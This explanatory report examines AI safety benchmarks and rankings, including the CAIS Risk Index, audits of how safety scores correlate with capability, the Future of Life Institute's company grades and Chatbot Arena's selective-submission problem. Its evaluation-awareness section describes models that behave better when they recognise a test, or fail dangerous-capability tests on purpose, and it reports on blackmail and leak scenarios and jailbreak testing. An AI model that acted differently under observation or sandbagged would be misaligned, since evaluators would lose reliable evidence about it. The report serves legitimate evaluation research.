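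HarmBench can be run in different ways. Like Microsoft, Stanford CRFM gives the model the harmful requests directly, while the original version disguises them with 16 attack methods, according to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that on another safety test, AILuminate, every model did worse when testers tried to jailbreak it. The Risk Index includes deliberate attacks, through Agent Red Teaming, but they make up only a sixth of the score.

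The index also appears not to penalize refusing harmless requests. A model that refused everything would presumably do well on most of the six tests despite being useless. Scale AI's *Fortress* addresses this by pairing each dangerous prompt with a corresponding harmless one. It ranks models by their tendency to produce harmful material and puts the score for mistaken refusals in brackets, so readers can tell a careful model from an unhelpful one.

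### How ability affects a safety score

A safety test is most useful to a buyer when it measures something that an ability test doesn't. The calibration part of the Risk Index shows how hard this is. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in every answer. If it gets 20% of the questions right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 70 points. A more capable successor gets 60% right with the same reported confidence, so the gap shrinks to 30 points. If the Center scored the test by this gap, the Risk Index would fall by almost 7 points, even though the new model is no better at recognising when it is likely to be wrong.

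Greater ability can also make the score worse, as with the chemistry in Microsoft's tables. Scale AI argues that the Virology Capabilities Test measures dual-use knowledge, not the strength of a model's safeguards. The Center uses the test's refusal set, so its score presumably also reflects the model's willingness to answer. Even so, a model might look safe only because it knows no virology, and a later version that learned the subject would get a higher risk score. A gain in general knowledge could therefore raise the Risk Index, lower it or leave it unchanged.

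Researchers at the Center had worried about this problem before they built the dashboard. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, gave each of dozens of models a single capability score. The score combined the model's results on standard ability tests, weighted to best capture the differences between models. The researchers then calculated how closely the results of each safety test correlated with that score.

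Results on many safety tests closely tracked models' general capability. A developer could therefore train a more capable model, see its safety results improve and present the improvement as progress on safety, which is the practice the paper's title describes. A safety test that correlates closely with capability can still be accurate, since more capable models may really be better at spotting a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, which benefits their users. But when the safety scores in a table mostly repeat the capability scores, they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

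### An audit of three safety tests

The models in *Safetywashing* are long out of date, and newer evidence is less uniform. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer choosing a model can substitute one safety score for another. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 through agent safety tests, and 18 completed all three main tests.

In R-Judge, the model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. In InjecAgent, the model works as an agent and encounters malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools. In AgentHarm, it receives harmful multi-step tasks, and the score depends on how much of them it completes. The table shows four of the 18 models, with their ranks in brackets. Higher scores are safer in every column, and the R-Judge figure is the share of safe records that the model labelled safe.

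| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (joint 6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 (14th) | 0.81 (9th) | 0.24 (joint last) |

A buyer who read only the AgentHarm results would choose Llama-3.1-8B, which came last on R-Judge and second to last on InjecAgent. It also had the second-lowest score of the 18 models on difficult science questions. That may help explain its success on AgentHarm, because the test counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, just as it does a refusal.

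Wang and colleagues don't take the disagreement as proof that any of the tests is bad, since the three measure different behaviours. They did find a flaw in R-Judge's official score, which is called F1. It combines precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labels every record "unsafe" finds all the unsafe ones, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.527, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, would give the program 0.5, the same as random guessing.

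Wang and colleagues measured ability by combining each model's results on GPQA Diamond and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They compared ability with safety using rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. A correlation of −1 means the two orders are opposite, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The result depended on the safety measure, and even on the scoring rule within one test. R-Judge had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU when scored by balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 when scored by the share of harmless records recognised. In fictional scenarios that gave a model the chance to blackmail someone or leak information, the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and good conduct. Resistance to jailbreaks had almost no relation to knowledge, at 0.08. When Wang and colleagues roughly doubled the number of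 models, the correlation with knowledge changed to −0.16 for good conduct and 0.34 for jailbreak resistance. On this evidence, an official can't assume that a more knowledgeable model is either safer or more dangerous.

Such patterns are especially unreliable when a table covers few models. Scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm were negatively correlated (−0.64) among the first seven models with results on both tests, but the correlation among all 18 models was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The contrast between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 at the launch of the Risk Index involves only two models, so it can't show how ability and risk relate in general.

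Wang and colleagues found closer agreement between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for knowledge. The comparison covered only 19 models, so the true figure could be much lower. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so they ought to agree. Across the safety tests, the median correlation was only 0.22. These results suggest that a test can measure one well-defined danger, but they give little support to the idea that safety is a general property that a single number could capture.

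The audit has limits as evidence about the Risk Index. Wang and colleagues didn't include any of the Center's six tests or examine dashboards that combine several scores, and they ran each model only once per test. The Center could settle much of the question for its own index by publishing how the six tests correlate with one another and with its ability tables.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* uses a different measure, also called a Risk Index, with a separate score for each hazard, so readers need to check which index a claim refers to. The paper found that reasoning models were far more capable than other models but only about as safe, which is further evidence that safety doesn't simply follow ability.

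### Estimates and mixed evidence

A composite can also hide where its numbers came from. The ten-model comparison in *EvalSafetyGap* contains some estimates and draws on developers' own model cards and safety reports as well as independent evaluations. Readers can't tell estimates from measurements once they are averaged together. Because the comparison also gives points for disclosure, a developer could improve its result by publishing more documents without changing how its model behaves.

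Filling the gaps with other people's test results would not be easy either. *EvalSafetyGap* found no method covering several aspects of safety that testers had applied consistently to all the models in its comparison. Testers use different attacks, allow different numbers of attempts and judge the answers differently. The number of attempts alone can change a result greatly. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 15 attempts has a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. Gray Swan's tracker allows 15 attacks in its test of hidden instructions, according to iAfrica, so its figures are not comparable with those from a test that allows one.

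The Center avoids most of these problems by running the same tests on every model. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends going further and reporting ability, disclosure and behaviour in safety tests separately, without an overall safety score.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. It is a much bigger problem for safety scores than for reasoning scores. A model that recognises a physics exam could do badly on purpose, but to do well it still has to solve the problems. A model may only need to recognise a safety test to pass it, because it has already learned what good behaviour looks like. But a buyer wants to know how the model will behave when it believes the consequences are real.

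Deliberate failure is mainly a worry in tests of dangerous abilities, such as virology, where a low score looks good. A model that failed on purpose would seem harmless until somebody got it to use its full ability.

An invented example shows how a model's awareness of being tested can reverse a ranking. Model R does something harmful in 20% of real situations. It recognises three-quarters of tests and does harm in only 2% of those, but in 20% of the rest. Its measured rate of harm is therefore 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 20%, or 6.5%. Model S has a rate of 10% both in tests and in real use. The index would rank R as safer, although R causes harm twice as often in real use. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the statistical uncertainty without correcting the ranking.

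This concern applies to Claude Opus 4.5, the first leader of the Risk Index. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic's internal safety audit found the model safer than earlier models but noted a tendency towards evaluation awareness and dishonesty. Its score of 33.6 may therefore be too flattering, but the model may also not have recognised the Center's tests, or may have behaved the same way regardless. Readers can't tell which from the score alone.

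The tests in fictional settings could exaggerate the danger if a model lies and steals in a text adventure because it understands that it is playing a game, much as a kind person may be ruthless at Monopoly. They could also understate the danger if the model behaves well because it has recognised a well-known safety test. There's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Testers can look for evaluation awareness by changing the test and seeing whether the model behaves differently. If it behaves worse once the signs of a test are gone, its original score overstated its safety. In September 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an unreleased model for evaluation awareness, among other things. It checked its findings by removing or altering key features of the test environment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing*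 (2025). In April 2026 AISI published a related study of what an agent can learn about its test environment from inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer system.

An index could publish each model's score with and without obvious signs that the model is being tested, and treat a large difference as a warning. A small difference would be encouraging but not conclusive, since the testers might have missed a clue that revealed the test.

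### Three ways to combine ability and safety

Suppose an official has to choose between two models and has reliable ability and safety scores for each, from 0 to 100, where higher is better. (The official would subtract the Risk Index from 100 to fit this scale, so 33.6 would become 66.4.) Model P is very capable but not very safe, while model Q is moderately good at both.

| Model | Ability | Safety | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | With a safety floor of 50 |
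|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 30 | 60 | 52 | Excluded |
| Q | 60 | 58 | 59 | 59 | Allowed |

The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, puts P first. To get the geometric mean, the official multiplies the two scores and takes the square root. This gives √(90 × 30) ≈ 52 for P and √(60 × 58) ≈ 59 for Q, so Q comes first. With a safety floor, the official excludes any model that scores below 50 on safety and ranks the rest by ability, which leaves only Q.

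Ten extra points of ability raise the arithmetic mean as much as ten extra points of safety, but the geometric mean rises more when the weaker score improves. P would gain 8 points by raising its safety from 30 to 40, but less than 3 by raising its ability from 90 to 100. High ability can still make up for low safety. With a safety score of 40, P would have a geometric mean of 60 and overtake Q, although it would still be well below the floor.

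The geometric mean also depends on where the safety scale starts. If a tester added very easy questions that gave every model 40 extra points, P's safety score would be 70 and Q's would be 98. The geometric means would then be 79 and 77, so P would lead, although the difference in safety would still be 28 points. Under an arithmetic mean, adding the same number of points to every model doesn't change the order. A geometric mean therefore makes sense only if zero has a definite meaning, such as failing every test.

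A strong argument for a single number is that somebody has to make the trade-off between ability and safety anyway. A hospital manager who sees separate scores for each still has to choose one model, and may simply pick the one with the highest ability. The builder of a combined index makes the trade-off in public, where others can criticise it. A single number is also easy to quote, so developers have a reason to compete on it. But it imposes one trade-off on everyone, and developers can raise their scores by improving whichever part is easiest.

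Two columns let buyers with different needs choose different models. A company that wants a model to summarise public documents might reasonably prefer P, while a school should probably prefer Q. If one model is worse than another on both scores, a buyer can reject it without deciding how to weight the scores. The Microsoft chart that Liu announced works this way. Two columns may still be too few, because safety itself involves trade-offs. Stanford HAI reports that training techniques meant to improve one aspect of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse.

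**A floor** on the safety score prevents a developer from making up for poor safety with high ability, just as a driving examiner fails a candidate who parks perfectly but runs a red light. But a tiny difference in score can then decide whether a company may sell its model. If the floor is 50 and a model's score of 52 could be wrong by five points, its true score may be below the floor. A cautious official would require the lower end of the range, here 47, to clear the floor. Developers also have little reason to improve safety beyond the floor unless the index continues to show the scores above it.

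A minimum score works better when applied to each test than to the average. On HELM Safety, all six models with results would have passed a minimum average of 0.8. A minimum of 0.5 on each test would have excluded Grok-4 and DeepSeek's R1, which scored 0.40 and 0.47 on HarmBench.

For a law or a purchasing rule, separate floors for the most serious dangers seem the best of these options, with two columns for the models that pass. Officials would still have to decide where to set each floor, and current tests are little help. Wang and colleagues warn that none of the outside measures in their audit estimates the harm a model does in real use. A floor of 50 would therefore rest on officials' judgement about acceptable risk, which they should explain when setting the rule.

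## Grading companies by expert panel: the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Center for AI Safety's test results are also one of 37 indicators that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses to grade AI companies. Others include whether a company protects whistleblowers and whether it supplies the military. The Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It has published four editions of the index since November 2024, most recently in July 2026.

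### How the panel reaches a grade

The Institute's staff first choose the indicators and the companies. For the Summer 2026 edition they kept the 35 indicators from Winter 2025 and added two, on safety incidents and military use. They picked nine companies, mainly those with the most capable models, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. The indicators fall into six domains:

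| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, testing by outsiders before release |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmark results, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Rules for what the company does when a model becomes dangerous |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling far more capable AI |
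| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Incident reporting, voluntary pledges, positions on AI laws |

The staff then gather evidence, mostly from public sources such as research papers, company policies, news reports and the documents that developers publish with each new model. In April 2026 they also emailed the nine companies a 35-question survey about things that companies rarely publish, and five answered. The staff set out their findings in grading sheets, indicator by indicator.

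Seven outside reviewers graded this evidence. Six were academics, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the seventh runs an advocacy group. In each domain within their expertise, reviewers gave every company one letter grade, from A+ to F. They didn't grade indicators separately, and each reviewer decided how much an indicator should count. The Institute converts the letters to numbers (4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, and so on down to 0 for an F). It then averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and averages the six domain scores.

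### What changed between editions

The table combines the Summer 2026 results with those of the Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the edition before that.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered survey, Winter 2025 | Answered survey, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | Yes | Yes |
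| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) | No | No |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | No | No |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 (F) | – | No |

The three leading companies' scores barely changed between the last two editions. OpenAI lost 0.03 points, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C because a C+ starts at 2.3. The Institute reports this grade inconsistently, as a C in its table but a C+ in its text. Anthropic's total held steady even though its grade changed in every domain, rising in four and falling in two.

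Anthropic's safety framework grade rose from C+ in Winter 2025 to B-, even though it was one of four companies that had weakened their pledges to pause development. Of the four, only Google DeepMind got a lower framework grade than in Winter 2025. Reviewers found Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with defined thresholds and outside reviews of its risk reports, and they seem to have given that more weight than the weaker pledge.

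Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth after it published a fuller safety framework and ran more tests. Its grade for current harms fell, and one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. Reviewers complained of "gaping holes" in its testing and found no procedure connecting its risk thresholds to decisions about releasing a model.

DeepSeek's score nearly tripled between the first two editions in the table and then fell by more than half. The company's conduct may have changed that much, but the panel changed too. It had six members in Summer 2025, eight in Winter 2025 and seven in Summer 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Institute could find out how much of a swing comes from the panel by asking new reviewers to regrade some of the old evidence.

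### Conduct or disclosure?

The index is meant to grade conduct, but the reviewers mostly see what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The index also leaves out some important practices, such as spending on security to prevent the theft of model weights, because companies rarely disclose them.

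In the grading sheet on biological and chemical risks, the entries for Anthropic and OpenAI describe expert testing at length. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral read "Not Mentioned", and all three got an F for risk assessment. They may have run no tests, or run them and kept the results private. A buyer has reason to be wary either way, but a regulator would need to know which it was to decide whether to require testing or publication of the results.

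For the Chinese companies, some of the evidence is about the law rather than what the companies do. The sheet on incident reporting has the same entry for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The entry describes their legal duty to report unlawful content and misuse, but not whether any of them has ever reported an incident.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, avoids this confusion because it is presented as a measure of disclosure only. Its average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, partly because the criteria changed, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). IBM scored highest, with 95, while Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Anthropic's first place on the Safety Index therefore can't be due to openness alone.

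### When a company doesn't answer

In each of the last two editions, every company that answered the survey ranked above every company that didn't. The two companies that switched between those editions were xAI, which stopped answering and fell three places, and Meta, which started answering and rose two.

This doesn't prove that answering raises a company's grade. Companies that take safety seriously are probably more willing to fill in a safety survey, and Meta and xAI also changed in other ways. Z.ai answered both times, and its governance grade still fell from D to F. But not answering does directly lower a company's score, because answering the survey is one of the ten indicators under Information Sharing. If those ten counted equally, full marks on this one would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score, which is more than the 0.05 xAI needed to reach a D-.

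Reviewers have good reason to count silence against a company. OpenAI told the Institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. For xAI, the sheet records "No information found" about such commitments. If reviewers gave xAI the benefit of the doubt, OpenAI would have been better off saying nothing. But a reader who sees only the final grade can't tell known failings from gaps in the evidence.

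Mushkani (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, offers a way to show the difference. Mushkani's AI Pluralism Index rates how far the people affected by AI can influence the organisations that build it. Each indicator gets between 0 and 1 point, and the index reports three scores:

lower bound = points on known indicators / number of all indicators

known-only score = points on known indicators / number of known indicators

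upper bound = (points on known indicators + number of unknown indicators) / number of all indicators

The lower bound counts everything unknown as zero, and the upper bound counts it as full marks. The index also reports coverage, the share of indicators with evidence. In this invented example, company A has evidence on four of ten indicators and earns 2.5 points, while company B has evidence on all ten and earns 5.

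| Company | Coverage | Lower bound | Known-only score | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| B | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Company A ranks first on the known-only score, perhaps because it published only favorable documents, while Company B ranks first on the lower bound, which a company can't raise by withholding information. Mushkani recommends using the lower bound with minimum levels of coverage for purchasing decisions, and the known-only score with the full range for research.

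In the pilot, OpenAI had the highest known-only score, 0.32, with coverage of about 40%. Anthropic came second, with a score of 0.20 and coverage of about 28%. Mushkani computes the scores separately for four areas and averages them. If coverage was similar in all four, OpenAI's range would run from about 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from about 0.06 to 0.78. The ranges overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from the pilot which company gives outsiders more influence.

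A weakness of the method is that Mushkani's general scoring guide gives a zero when there is no verifiable document, a case that is hard to distinguish from "unknown". If a coder records a zero instead of an unknown, the known-only score falls but the lower bound stays the same, which is another reason for buyers to prefer the lower bound.

The Future of Life Institute would have to change its procedure to adopt these formulas, because its reviewers grade whole domains. But it could publish the number of indicators in each domain for which it found evidence about a company. Readers could then tell whether an F reflects bad conduct or a lack of evidence.

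### How far the reviewers agreed

The Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential and publishes only the averages, so nobody outside it can tell how far the reviewers agreed. An average of 2.0 from four reviewers could come from four Cs or from two As and two Fs.

The published comments show at least one disagreement, over governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. The reviewers had no common rule for missing evidence, so they may have graded the same blank entry differently.

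If seven reviewers grade a domain and their grades typically differ from the average by one full letter, the standard error of that average is 1/√7, or about 0.38 grade points, more than the step from a C to a C+. Averaging six domains reduces the error, and a reviewer who is equally harsh on every company doesn't change the ranking. Even so, the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is almost certainly meaningless.

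Confidentiality presumably makes it easier for reviewers to be blunt about companies they may have to deal with. But the Institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers. Mushkani plans to have two people code a sample of the evidence for each release and to report how often they agree.

### A campaigner as grader

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the Institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that its reviewers include prominent people who share that concern. When the latest edition came out, one reviewer, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", according to the Institute. The Institute chooses both the indicators and the reviewers who grade companies on them, so its views may decide what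 counts as safe.

One indicator does look more like a test of opinion than of safety. It records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. A company could oppose that ban and still test its models carefully. But the indicator can't have affected grades much, since Z.ai, the only company whose chief executive had signed, got a D for Information Sharing.

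The Existential Safety domain has much more influence because it makes up a sixth of the overall score. The Institute says that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover this subject, and it included the domain because it considers the need pressing. Without it, Anthropic would score about 2.9, which is a B-. The headline finding that no company did better than a C+ therefore depends on the Institute's decision to include this domain, though the top four companies would finish in the same order without it.

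The Institute replies that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that it leaves all grading to them. It also publishes the grading sheets, so companies can point out factual errors and anyone can check the evidence. This is more than most rankings offer. But the sheets don't show how a reviewer got from the evidence to a grade, and independent reviewers can't correct for bias in the questions the Institute gives them.

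Mistral raised a different objection, telling Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. The objection is fair for one indicator, which covers whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by retraining the model. This is very hard to prevent once anyone can download the weights. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral had neither. Z.ai also releases open-weight models and scored more than twice as high.

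### Why a company's grade doesn't identify the safer model

The grades don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns. Only four of the 37 indicators are results of safety benchmarks. If the indicators within each domain counted equally, those four would make up about 7% of the overall score.

One grade also covers all of a company's models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, 62.8%, according to iAfrica. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on a different test, of resistance to hidden malicious instructions, with attackers succeeding only 2.3% of the time. The two tests measure different dangers, so they don't establish which model is safer overall. But a buyer would want to know both results and can't learn them from Google DeepMind's C.

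The models also change faster than the grades. The Summer 2026 edition uses evidence up to 3 June, when the sheets listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gray Swan has since tested newer models from the same companies, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

A company grade is more useful for questions about the company itself, such as whether it is likely to report an incident or keep a promise after the sale. It also suits laws that put duties on developers, since a regulator has to decide which companies to inspect first. But it wouldn't help a hospital choose between two Google models, because both would carry Google's C.

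## Ranking by public vote: Chatbot Arena and selective submission

Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of anyone who visits its website, whereas the Future of Life Institute uses grades from seven experts. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and now belongs to a company called Arena, formerly LMArena. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), users have made more than 10 million comparisons, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite the rankings when they launch a model.

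Users keep writing new questions, so a developer can't simply train a model on a fixed list. But a vote records which answer the voter preferred, and the voter doesn't have to check whether it was correct. Surge AI went through 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge competes with Arena for customers, so I'd want somebody else to repeat the review before relying on it.

### From votes to a rating

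The simplest ranking would list the share of comparisons that each model won. That would be unfair to a model that mostly met strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which gives every model a positive number for its strength:

chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Arena publishes ratings instead of raw strengths, on a scale like the one for chess players. An extra 400 points means ten times the strength, so the formula becomes:

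chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B) / 400))

If model A has a rating of 1,300 and model B has 1,200, the chance that A wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%. With a 15-point gap, the chance is only 52%, so a model can lead the table even though users prefer its closest rival almost half the time.

The formula has the same form as Epoch AI's, with an opposing model in place of a test, so Arena can also compare models that were never paired against each other. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, A should beat C 76% of the time.

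This works only if chains of shared opponents link all the models and the questions stay similar over time. The method also assumes that each rating comes from a fair sample of a model's results, which isn't true when a developer tests several versions and publishes only the best score.

### What the audit found

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) combined records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. They disclose this and explain that they started investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than closed models.

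Between January and March 2025 the researchers also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the live site and looked for unreleased models listed under code names. They counted 27 from Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Arena's separate ranking for image tasks had another 16 from Meta. They found none from academic laboratories. A developer could see how each version scored, release the best one and leave the other scores unpublished.

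Large developers also received far more of the data, partly because Arena showed some models much more often. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7% and another 41 models, classed as fully open-source, shared 8.9%. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all comparisons in a single day, against 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Developers also get more data by adding private versions. Cohere's share of the questions rose from 5.9% with one version on the site to 19.4% with three.

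Arena data is useful to developers because users' questions recur. Of the questions that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure how much a developer could gain from training on this data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They tested each copy on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. On Arena-Hard, an OpenAI model judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

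| Arena data in training mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while academic knowledge fell slightly. This is decent evidence that a developer can train a model for Arena's kind of question without making it better in general. It doesn't show that the model's Arena rating would rise by a similar amount, because no human voted. Some of the gain may also come from learning to answer chat questions at all, which the model might have learned from any large set of conversations.

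Retiring models can also distort Arena's rankings. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model retired early keeps a rating based mostly on English questions. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of the others.

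### Why it pays to submit many versions

If a developer submits ten equally good versions of a model, and each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, each version has a 7% chance of being rated at least 15 points too high. The chance that none of the ten is rated that much too high is 0.93^10, or about half. The highest of the ten ratings will therefore be at least 15 points too high about half the time, and its average error will also be about 15 points.

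| Versions tested | Expected error in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 20 | 19 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The first few extra versions help most. An error of 10 rating points is realistic. With 1,000 votes, an average model's measured win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and one rating point changes the win rate by about 0.14 percentage points. The standard error is therefore about 11 rating points, ignoring ties and errors in the opponents' ratings.

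Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

In a simulation, the researchers put the gain from testing 20 versions at about 50 points. Random error of 10 points alone would produce a gain of only 19. A gain of 50 would require the ratings to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, so either the versions also differ in how much voters like them or the error is much larger. I'd ignore the 100-point gain from ten versions given in a summary in the same paper, because it would require a standard deviation of about 65 points.

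The part of the gain that comes from luck should shrink after release as new users vote, though the developer may already have announced its first place by then. If a model got its 15 extra points from 1,000 votes and then collects 2,000 more, the error falls to about 5 points because the lucky votes are now only a third of the total.

Real differences between the versions don't fade in this way. If one version flatters users more than the others, new voters will probably like it too. A company building a chat app might be happy with a ranking that rewards the version users enjoy most, but the same ranking would mislead an official who wants to know how well a model reasons.

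### The Llama 4 episode

The version of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena's ranking was not the one Meta released to the public. Surge AI writes that Meta had tuned the ranked version for the leaderboard. When asked what time it was, that version avoided the question and gave a list of options with bold text and emojis. Surge is again criticising a competitor, and we can't judge from one odd answer how the model usually behaved.

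The mismatch matters more than the emojis because anyone who chose Maverick for its rank received a different model. More votes would only have measured the wrong model more precisely. Singh and colleagues point out that nothing at the time guaranteed that a ranked model matched the one customers could use. They also never saw the scores of Meta's 27 private versions, so they couldn't work out how much Meta gained by choosing among them.

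### Arena's reply

Arena disputed much of the audit. It put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the researchers of leaving out models such as Llama and Gemma when they reported a share of 8.8%. The paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure, so the two sides mainly disagree about which models to call open.

Arena argued that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation of private testing arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as more votes arrive. The criticism is fair, and Arena's figure roughly matches the arithmetic above. But the estimate includes only the gain from luck, not what a developer gains by finding the version that best suits Arena's voters. Arena considers that second gain a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers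 find their best model.

Arena also objected that the scores of the two identical Cohere models were within each other's margin of error. This is true, but it hardly supports Arena's position, because a developer that sees both scores and publishes the higher one benefits from that error.

As for favouritism, Arena said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. It also denied that the policy was secret. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, had announced "preview testing" with commercial and open-source developers in a post of 1 March 2024. But in the same reply Arena promised to "explicitly state" in future that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier rules hadn't made this clear.

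Willison, a programmer who writes a blog about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first public responses didn't address cherry-picking. Arena had stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases. That rule stops a developer from advertising the score of a model nobody can use, but the developer can still choose which model to release after seeing all the scores.

### The rules now

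The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dates from 30 April 2026. It meets some of the researchers' demands:

| What Singh and colleagues asked for | What Arena does now |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Gives private scores only to the developer |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Allows several, with no limit except its own capacity |
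| List all retired models | Keeps a public list |
| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | Has no such rule |
| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Usually shows models equally often, but may favour new and leading ones |

Arena now marks a score as preliminary if it tested the model anonymously before release, and removes the label once enough new votes have come in. This policy covers more models than Arena's original promise, which applied only to developers that had tested more than ten versions at once. But it doesn't specify how many new votes are enough, whereas the promise set the number at 2,000.

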